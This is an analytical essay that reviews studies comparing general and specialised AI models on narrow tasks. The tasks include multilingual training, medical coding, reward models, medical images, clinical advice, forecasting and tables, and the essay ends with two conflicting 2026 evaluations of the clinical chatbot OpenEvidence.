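The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the size term by about 8%, since 2 to the power 0.11 is 1.08, and lowers the data term by about 3%. Going from one language to 50 raises the size term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%. Languages compete for capacity, but text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

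The fall in the data term depends on every language keeping all its own text. If a builder quadruples the number of languages without adding data or parameters, each language gets a quarter of its former share. The published results imply a β of about 0.15, in which case both terms rise by roughly 16%.

To add the languages without worsening the loss on any of them, the builder has to enlarge the model and its training data. Longpre and colleagues derive that, to do this with the least compute, multiplying the number of languages by r requires r^(φ/α) times the parameters and r^(1+ψ/β) times the total data. A fourfold expansion therefore needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.84. The alternative is to train four separate models of the original size, each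 for a quarter of the languages.

| Relative to the original model | One shared model | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.84 | 4 |
| Total training data | 2.74 | 4 |
| Data per language | 0.69 | 1 |
| Parameters to store | 1.4 | 4 |
| Parameters used on each token | 1.4 | 1 |

The saving in training compute is only 4%, and it could easily vanish with a different set of languages, because the underlying exponent is 0.97 and an exponent of 1 would mean no saving. The shared model also needs about 40% more compute each time someone uses it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs 32% less text per language. That matters little for English, which has 2.8 trillion tokens in the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, but a great deal for Swahili, which has 770 million.

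On this evidence, premise 1 is right about models of a fixed size, but the penalty is mild and a builder can remove it by using a moderately larger model. The penalty for each added language was also smaller in larger models. But the exponents may not carry over to other kinds of breadth, because predicting French and predicting Spanish are much more alike than assigning medical codes to discharge notes and writing software.

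Even between languages, the effects vary widely. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. If the second language had no effect (a score of zero), the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens to reach the loss that the monolingual model reaches with 42 billion. Pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, which corresponds to about 94 billion tokens, and pairs with different scripts scored −0.39, or about 100 billion. Most of these scores are estimates from a predictor fitted to the pairs the researchers trained. Some close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other, but help was often one-sided. A task with plenty of its own data has less to gain from sharing a model, and English, which was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages, had the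 largest efficiency loss from multilingual training.

Foroutan and colleagues found no such penalty for English in a different set-up. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion English tokens each and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The English loss was 2.678 with 25 other languages and with 400. But they had added the languages in their natural proportions, so most of the added languages supplied very little text. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute such penalties to finite capacity and noisy text in rare languages, not to the number of languages. Even their smallest mixture combined English with 25 other languages, so the experiment can't show what English lost by sharing a model with those. The two studies are compatible if the penalty depends on how much of the training goes to other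 languages rather than on how many languages there are.

### Training from scratch or starting from a general model

A developer who wants a model for one language can avoid sharing by training from scratch, or can continue training a multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages, using 2-billion-parameter models. The multilingual model, already trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages, was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

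The comparison doesn't count the first trillion tokens used to train the fine-tuned model, which is fair for a builder who can download the pretrained model. It also suggests that starting from a general model eventually becomes a disadvantage, although Longpre and colleagues don't explain why the crossover comes when it does. The compute needed to reach the crossover grew roughly as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as N^0.65, so doubling the model's size increases it by more than half.

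Few narrow fields have that much text. Even Chinese, with 125 billion tokens in the collection, falls short of the lowest crossover unless the model is trained on the same text repeatedly. A hospital with a few hundred annotated notes has far less. So unless the job can be done without a language model, as with KIRI's dictionary, a specialist model will realistically usually start from a general one. Training a specialist from scratch would mostly give better results only where data are abundant.

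### Conflicting gradients are a poor warning sign

If opposed gradients cause negative transfer, measuring them should show which tasks to keep apart. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients, g_A · g_B / (|g_A| |g_B|), which is negative when they conflict. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested this on images divided into 20 small recognition tasks, such as telling five kinds of fish apart. They trained three of the tasks alongside random sets of partner tasks.

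More gradient conflict between tasks went with worse behaviour during training, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. The fish task even reached its best accuracy when trained with the tasks whose gradients conflicted with it most. Shared and separate models could also fit the training data equally well and still differ on new data, often from early in training, so negative transfer is not simply a failure to fit the training data. These results may explain why training methods that reduce gradient conflict often do no better than ordinary joint training.

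*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) reports a much better result with molecular properties. When the tasks used the same molecules, gradient similarity predicted the benefit of joint training with a correlation of 0.71. Pairs of tasks with similar gradients gained 2.3% on average, and pairs with low similarity lost 1.8%. But when Zhang and Cheng reduced the overlap in molecules to below about 30%, gradient similarity no longer reflected how the tasks were related.

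That condition could explain the disagreement, because the image tasks had no pictures in common. It also makes the measure less useful for general language models, whose tasks mostly use different texts. Developers can't yet tell from such a model's gradients which narrow task is made worse by sharing the model. Routing different inputs to different parameters is one attempt to reduce interference without first identifying the affected task.

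### Where separate models won

Search engines and similar systems rely on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. In *Improving General Text Embedding Model*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained separate embedding models to find passages that answer a query and to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a joint model to do both. In Chinese, the joint model did worse than the separate ones on 13 of 16 test tasks. In English, it did worse on 12 of 25, about what we would expect by chance if sharing made no difference.

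The researchers also found that after joint training on two datasets, the model's weights ended up closer to where training on the larger dataset alone would have put them. Training the models separately and then combining their weights gave better results than joint training, so at least part of the loss came from how the tasks were trained together, rather than from having to fit them into one model.

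Unequal data has a stronger effect in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025). The dataset had 52,388 alloys with a measured electrical resistivity, but only 800 with a measured hardness and 840 labelled by whether they form a glass. Joint training lowered R², the share of the variation that a model explains, from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness.

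Kang reduced the amount of resistivity data to test whether the imbalance was the cause. With 1,000 resistivity examples, the joint model's R² for hardness was 0.830, about the same as the separate model's. It rose to 0.866 with 5,000 examples but fell to 0.668 with the full set.

Kang also blames conflicting gradients, citing a further experiment in which a method for removing the conflict raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855 while lowering the resistivity score from 0.874 to 0.852. But the measured cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0002, which is nearly perpendicular, so there was little conflict to remove. The method may have helped for some other reason, such as giving hardness more weight.

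The glass-forming task seemed to gain, as the proportion of glass-forming alloys correctly identified rose from 62% to 72%. However, discrimination fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.912. The joint model classified alloys as glass-forming more readily, which also produced more false alarms. That is useful for screening candidates, but it isn't clear that the model got better at telling the two groups apart.

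Experiments on sharing seldom measure much beyond average performance. Longpre and colleagues measured loss, and most others measured accuracy or a similar score. Loss penalises confident mistakes, but average loss can't show whether a model's confidence is well calibrated or whether its worst errors have become worse. Sharing could therefore harm reliability more or less than it harms average performance.

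Kang offers a little evidence that joint models make more severe errors than separate ones, at least on hardness. When each task had its own network and the networks were only encouraged to stay similar, the largest hardness error was 1.95, compared with 3.11 under full sharing. But the test set had only 120 alloys, the largest error comes from just one of them, and the 95th-percentile error rose slightly with this change, from 1.00 to 1.05.

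## Accuracy of general and specialised models on narrow tasks

Premise 2 is that the general models people can get do worse on narrow tasks than the specialised models they can get. Researchers have compared the two directly in many tests, mostly of accuracy, and each type does better in some of them. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in how much help each type of model received.

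### Medical codes and reward models

One of the widest gaps is in linking clinical notes to SNOMED CT codes, where KIRI's dictionary beat three general models that had to guess which phrases the annotators would mark. In another set-up, Born and colleagues removed that handicap by giving each general model the exact phrases, so that it only had to choose the codes. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly for 45% of phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 39% and GPT-5.2 for 30%. KIRI had to find the phrases itself, and it found and correctly coded 78% of them. So guessing which phrases to mark can't be the whole problem. (Oddly, Opus did better when it picked its own phrases, at 55%. The researchers supplied the phrases in batches of 50, which may have hurt.)

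Invented codes were about as common here as in the other set-ups without retrieval. The general models seldom repeated an invented code, so invented codes make up a larger share, 34% to 53%, when each distinct code is counted only once. Roughly another 4% were real codes that SNOMED CT has retired.

Specialised systems did not always do better, however. Amazon Comprehend Medical is a commercial service that extracts medical information from text, and it never invents codes. Born and colleagues scored it generously, giving credit if any of its top five suggestions was right, but it still found and coded 50% of the annotated phrases, against 55% for Opus without retrieval. Of its answers, 40% were right, against 68% for Opus. It scored higher than Opus on IoU, the overlap score averaged over concepts, with 22% against 9%. The main difference between the two specialists is that KIRI had trained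 on notes from this collection and Amazon's service had not.

Small specialists have also done well as reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and sometimes to choose between a chatbot's draft answers. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned one small language model each to judge chat, reasoning and safety, and another on the data for all three. The table gives each model's accuracy at picking the better answer on the RewardBench benchmark.

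| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three smaller specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| All-in-one model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

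The all-in-one model is the fairest comparison for the specialists, since it had the same architecture and data. It scored 10.8 points lower than the three larger specialists. Their combined parameter count is three times as large, but that explains only part of the gap. The three smaller specialists total 450 million parameters, close to the all-in-one model's 400 million, and still scored 2.8 points higher overall, although they were slightly behind on safety. This is about as clear as any evidence in these studies that generality lowers accuracy. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Pan could choose the best training method for each specialist separately. Pan also tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but could not get a model that did well in every domain.

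The larger specialists scored about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning and 11 points lower on chat. These results favour the specialists because they saw both answers at once, which the official RewardBench procedure doesn't allow. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like.

### Medical images

General vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, learn mostly from web images, which look little like medical scans. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared general models with medical ones from the same families, mostly of similar size. They tested 18 models on 12 public datasets of X-rays, pathology slides, skin photographs, eye images and other material.

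The researchers scored the models that diagnosed diseases by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. They scored the models that answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about images by accuracy. They also adapted models by training a small classifier or a small set of extra weights on labelled images for the task.

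The table shows the estimated lead of the general models, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means that the medical models did better.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side adapted | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Only the general models adapted | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar image types | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

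Without adaptation, the medical models did better than the general ones, though for diagnosis the difference could be due to chance. The advantage was also inconsistent, as most of the medical models in one family beat their general counterparts on only some of the image types they had been trained on.

Adapting the general models reversed the result. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with some 223,000 labelled training images, adaptation raised the general models' average AUROC from 0.504, about chance, to 0.845. This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between an unadapted medical model and an adapted general one. A fair test of the two kinds of model would adapt both, since a hospital with labelled images could adapt the medical model too. None of the main comparisons does that for the image types the medical models were mainly trained on.

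For rare or unfamiliar image types, Zhong and colleagues adapted both the general and the medical models, and the general models did slightly better. They suggest that intensive medical training may make a model less able to transfer to new kinds of image, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. One of their examples, the retinal photograph dataset PAPILA, has only 56 test images. The general model BLIP-2 reached an AUROC of 0.867 on it, compared with 0.813 for the best medical model. But the three general models averaged 0.779, so the other two must have averaged about 0.735, well below the best medical model. BLIP-2 also has 1.2 billion parameters, more than any medical model in the diagnosis tests, so its size could explain its lead. And before any adaptation, the medical model LLaVA-Med did well on a type of retinal scan outside its medical training.

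### Open-ended medical advice

General models have a larger lead when the task is to advise a patient in free text. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified doctors had answered. A language model turned each doctor's advice into criteria, such as naming the likely cause, with weights from −10 to 10. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checked which criteria each tested model's reply met. A reply that earns 12 of a possible 20 points but loses 10 for a harmful suggestion scores 2/20, or 10%.

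Of the 38 models, GPT-5.2 did best, at 39.2%. The best medical model was Baichuan M3, from China, at 25.6%. On the criteria that concern safety, GPT-5.2 failed 38% and Baichuan M3 failed 48%, so the general model's lead was not confined to style or completeness. (Both OpenAI and Google have released much stronger general models since.)

Yan and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that general models consistently outperform medical ones. The best general model beat the best medical model by a wide margin, but the two kinds are mixed in the ranking below that. The medical model Baichuan M3 beat two general models, Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). Another medical model, MedGemma 27B, scored 5.9%, about level with the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%.

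Each set of scoring criteria comes from what doctors wrote in a forum thread, so a model can lose points for sound advice that the doctors didn't give. In a check on 50 cases, the automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with two physicians' scores. Some models' training data may also have included older cases, since 32 of the 38 models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. But that doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lead over Baichuan M3, because GPT-5.2 also led on cases from January 2026, by 36.8% to 24.5%.

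Medical training may have given so little advantage because few of the leading models' worst errors came from gaps in medical knowledge. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of each leading model's 100 worst replies. Gaps in medical knowledge accounted for at most about 8% of the failures, while 35% to 48% came from neglecting details about the patient, such as other illnesses or reasons to avoid a drug. Noticing which parts of a long message matter is a skill a model can learn from almost any kind of text.

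### Forecasting, genomics and satellite images

Developers in several scientific fields have built foundation models that learn from large collections of one kind of data, such as DNA sequences, and then perform many tasks in that field. Such a model is general within its field. Its specialised counterpart is usually much smaller and trained from scratch on the data for one task.

*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compares foundation models with small supervised models on more than 50 tasks. For each of 18 genomics tasks, an automated procedure designed and tuned a network with at most 10.5 million parameters. These networks scored 0.761 on average, compared with 0.725 for the best foundation model and 0.697 for one with 2.5 billion parameters. On satellite images, networks built by the same procedure scored 77.9, within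 a point of the best foundation model.

Xu and colleagues found that a linear forecasting formula with at most 513 parameters matched or beat most of the foundation models they tested. The formula predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier ones. Standard software usually lets such formulas look back about five steps, and allowing hundreds largely accounted for the result. The foundation models had looked better than they were because their developers had compared them with weak rivals, or only with one another.

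The genomics and satellite results don't cover models released since 2024, but there is newer evidence from forecasting. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion to Xu and colleagues. On real data that the foundation models had not seen, fine-tuned versions did not consistently perform much better than small models built for the task.

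Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released in August 2026. Public test data often end up in the training data of such models, so they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. TimesFM-3 forecast the next 12 steps of each series without further training. They compared it with classical methods that fit a formula to each series. The strongest of these was AutoARIMA, which chooses the form of the formula automatically.

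TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and series length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. The amount of history made a large difference. On one strongly seasonal process with a 12-month cycle, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's with at least four years of data. With only two years, AutoARIMA never fitted a seasonal pattern, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower.

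The worst case may matter more for reliability than the number of wins, and the general model's worst case was better. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length. AutoARIMA's reached 2.22 times, and the other classical methods had even higher maximums. A user who doesn't know what kind of series to expect would have reason to prefer TimesFM-3, even though some classical method would often beat it.

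The four other foundation models in the test had worst cases between 2.18 and 3.06, so that advantage is not a benefit of generality as such. It also disappears at longer forecast horizons. In a 48-step version of the test, one process had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 on average predicted a fall to 128. An average over many series can hide this kind of failure, and *Foundations without Fundamentals* describes other such failures.

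A person can solve the tests in that 2026 paper by eye, but three other forecasting models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, did poorly on plain exponential growth.

On real data, the two approaches are close. Ebrahim and colleagues compared AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 on 101 monthly macroeconomic series, with a test period from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended. They measured error relative to that of a simple rule that repeats past values. AutoARIMA averaged 0.540 and TimesFM-3 averaged 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. Which approach is more accurate may also depend on the field. *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Soni, Das and Guduguntla, 2026) found that specialists remained more precise in systems with strict physical constraints, while newer foundation models were rapidly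 catching up in finance.

### Tables

General models have made more progress on tables, such as loan records with one row per borrower. For decades the usual choice was gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees trained on that table. The main general alternative is TabPFN, a family of models from the company Prior Labs. A TabPFN model takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights.

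*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a leading tree method. TabPFN-3 was better on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender would lose.

*Beyond IID* (2026) found that open-source foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data. In grouped data, the test rows come from a group absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. This is a form of distribution shift, so a general model's good average performance on ordinary tables doesn't guarantee robustness.

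The newest version narrows these gaps. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks, including the one from *Beyond IID*. Tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs, which developed the model, produced these results itself and departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure for grouped data.

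### What decides the winner

| Study | Task | Basis of comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | Linking notes to SNOMED CT | Available systems; only KIRI trained on annotated notes | Specialist (KIRI) |
| Pan | Judging pairs of answers | Matched data and architecture | Specialists |
| Pan | Judging pairs of answers | Available systems; 400 million against 70 billion parameters | General model overall; near draw on reasoning |
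| Zhong and colleagues | Medical images, no adaptation | Same families, roughly matched size | Specialists, clearly only on questions |
| Zhong and colleagues | Unfamiliar medical images, both adapted | Same families, roughly matched size | General models, narrowly |
| Yan and colleagues | Free-text medical advice | Available systems | General model (GPT-5.2) |
| Xu and colleagues | Genomics | Small task-only models against foundation models | Specialists |
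| Ebrahim and colleagues | Forecasting | Available systems | Neither |
| *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* | Loan defaults and losses | TabPFN-3 against CatBoost | General model |

Yan and colleagues favour scale as the explanation for the success of general models, and GPT-5.2's lead in medical advice fits that explanation. But scale can't fully explain even the medical advice results, because Qwen3-14B, a general model, scored 15.4%, while MedGemma 27B, which has almost twice as many parameters, scored 5.9%. In medical coding, a dictionary beat some of the largest models then available.

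Output format caused some of the general models' failures, but it doesn't fully explain the specialists' advantage. GPT-5.2's IoU was 0.15% when it had to give the position of each phrase by counting characters, and 5.4% when it could quote the phrase and leave the counting to software. A dictionary can't produce a code that doesn't exist, but the general models still scored far below KIRI when retrieval restricted them almost entirely to real codes. Tables are stronger evidence that a fixed format doesn't in itself favour specialists, because general models often win there even though the output is a single label or number for each row.

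General models may also do well on some tasks because those tasks resemble their training data. Patients' questions on a forum are much like other text on the web, and the models in *LiveMedBench* did worse in less common fields such as dentistry and paediatric surgery. However, Born and colleagues found almost no relationship between how common a concept was in discharge notes and how often the models invented a code for it (correlation −0.04). TabPFN also does well on real tables despite learning from artificial ones.

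Access to labelled examples of the task explains more of the results. KIRI won with them, and Amazon's service, which had none, lost to Opus on two of the three measures. The general image models overtook the medical ones after training on labelled images. But more data doesn't always favour the specialist. When Xu and colleagues cut the task data to a fifth, only two of the genomics foundation models overtook the small networks. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations of series with a sudden jump in level, longer histories shifted the comparison towards TimesFM-3.

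Whether both models learned from the examples seems to matter more. In the comparisons involving medical codes and adapted image models, only the model that performed better had done so, so those results are weak evidence about whether generality itself reduces accuracy. In Pan's test of small reward models, the specialists and the all-in-one model learned from the same data, and the specialists still performed better. This directly supports premise 1, but only at a small scale. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew. Pan trained the all-in-one model at only one size, so we can't tell from this test whether the specialists' advantage would also shrink.

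## Why two 2026 studies of clinical AI tools disagree

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that searches the medical literature and answers with citations. It is free to verified clinicians in the United States, and it had 703,265 active users in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Also in June, two groups of researchers published comparisons between OpenEvidence and leading general models. One group found it worse than every general model tested, and the other found it better than every one. These studies are among the most direct tests of Premise 2, which is about the systems people can get.

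### The two trials

In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two competing clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first stage used 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini came first with 97.4%, and all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

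For the third stage, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Google's AI Overview, the free summary in its search results, averaged 3.27.

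*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence itself. 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again without knowing which system had written each one. They made 1,156 comparisons, each time judging on five measures whether one answer was better or the two were about equal.

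The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its comparisons against GPT-5.5, lost 14.7% and tied the rest, a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three.

| Win difference (points) | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
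|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |

OpenEvidence won on all five measures, though often by a small margin. When Feng and colleagues counted only the answers that physicians called "much better", its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

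### Where the questions came from

In both trials, the kind of system that doctors had originally chosen to ask did best on real queries. Their choices may partly explain this. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician Adam Rodman says he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each platform receives the questions it suits. OpenEvidence's engineers also have good reason to tune the product to the questions its users send.

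Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, offered a different explanation to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*. He said that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, and Palmer adds that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. This is hard to square with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print, all of which are a single sentence, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". (Half of their original pool included details about a patient, so some of the others were probably longer.)

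HealthBench is more informative because both groups used it. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14.1 points. Its lead was 24.7 points on questions from its own users, so it may have an advantage on those questions, but the confidence intervals overlap. In the NYU study, the general models beat OpenEvidence on HealthBench by at least 14 percentage points. The source of the questions can't explain that reversal, so at least part of the disagreement must have another cause.

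### Grading by criteria and grading in pairs

Grading is one possible reason for the disagreement. The published peer review of the NYU study shows that its first version relied on MedQA and HealthBench alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers to HealthBench, which is OpenAI's own benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. A referee objected to this circularity. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also the three general models under test. The referee thought this was better but not good enough, and added, "We are being played by the tech companies." By then the researchers had also added the 100 real queries, and they agreed to treat the physicians' scores as their main evidence.

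Bias among the model judges probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. Feng and colleagues had three general models and physicians judge the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 markedly preferred its own answers, but the model judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. The fixed criteria may matter more. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence complained of losing 20% on one HealthBench item for leaving out a particular email header. Kucharski adds that the company had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year earlier. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company publicised another perfect score, on MedQA, in September 2026.

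Physicians graded the answers to the real queries in both trials, but they judged different qualities. OpenEvidence's lowest score in the NYU study was for clarity (2.84), which Feng and colleagues didn't ask about. Its biggest lead in their study was for source quality, which the NYU physicians didn't score. That lead is odd, because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and could judge only the sources named in the text. When a separate group saw the citations too, the lead grew from 38.8 points to 59.3.

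Vishwanath and colleagues interpret the clarity score as a weakness in communication, not knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four marks, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is still below the general models' overall scores. The researchers sorted physicians' comments on low-scoring answers into categories. For OpenEvidence, 13 comments mentioned disorganised answers, but 15 mentioned missing clinical content and 12 mentioned a safety-critical omission. No general model had more than 4 comments about safety-critical omissions. Comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only suggestive, but they suggest that communication wasn't the only problem.

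UpToDate may have scored low simply because it refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark of 1, UpToDate's average on the queries it answered would be (3.17 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 3.68, which is as good as the general models' averages. Whether refusing makes a tool less reliable depends on whether it would have got those queries wrong, which an average mark can't show.

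Scoring in pairs also makes small differences count. A physician might give two good answers a 3 when reading them separately, but prefer the one with a useful extra detail when comparing them side by side. This should favour longer answers, as it did in Feng and colleagues' study. Claude's win difference on accuracy was 7.1 points when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may largely explain why it came last. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's win, however, because OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

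### Who the graders were

The physicians in both trials often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues used a different statistic on a similar scale and got 0.23 to 0.38 for four measures and 0.09 for ease of verification. Averages over many ratings can still be informative, and all 12 NYU graders ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But according to Feng and colleagues, those 12 came from a single institution, so they may have had similar tastes.

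Feng and colleagues' graders were more numerous and better matched to the questions, which should help them spot factual errors. But the median comparison took 127 seconds, hardly enough time to read two detailed answers and check their claims, so the physicians must have based their accuracy ratings largely on what they already knew. Specialists may also represent OpenEvidence's users poorly, since Harvard Medical School reports that clinicians often use it for questions outside their own specialty.

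OpenEvidence's own role is a more serious concern. Palmer reports that the company approached Feng's group three days after the NYU paper came out. OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the respondents. It wrote to 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. However, none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they fixed their statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

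These precautions protect the analysis, but not the selection of questions and graders. Physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may like its style of answer, and may recognise it even without a label. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among its registered users and 22.6 among other physicians, which is some sign of this. The second figure is still large, so familiarity can account for only part of the result. This comparison would not reveal a bias shared by users and non-users who chose to respond.

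OpenEvidence has also accused the NYU researchers of a conflict of interest. It says they asked for access to its system to power a competing product, were refused, and then published the study. Oermann told Spichak that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests.

### Versions, access and prompts

The two studies also tested different versions of OpenEvidence. Vishwanath and colleagues collected the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025. They collected the general models' answers in February 2026, three to five months later, which gave the general models an advantage on those two benchmarks. All the systems answered the real queries in February. Feng and colleagues used the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June.

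Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the February trial and lost to it in the June trial. GPT and Claude also lost to OpenEvidence in June, even though that trial tested newer versions of both. So if changes in the products explain the reversal, OpenEvidence must have improved a great deal in four months.

Another possible explanation is that the NYU study put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage. The researchers queried the general models through APIs, which let software query a system directly, but the companies behind the clinical tools offered them no API, so they entered every question by hand in a web browser. A referee called this unfair, and the researchers replied that they had no alternative. Feng and colleagues had access to OpenEvidence's API and used it specifically to avoid the formatting problems and cut-off text that can result from copying answers out of a web page. Such problems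 would lower clarity scores in particular.

A third research group has some evidence on this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested clinical tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In the July 2026 version of the study, every tool tested both by hand and through its API did worse by hand. The API tests came slightly later, so updates to the tools may be part of the reason.

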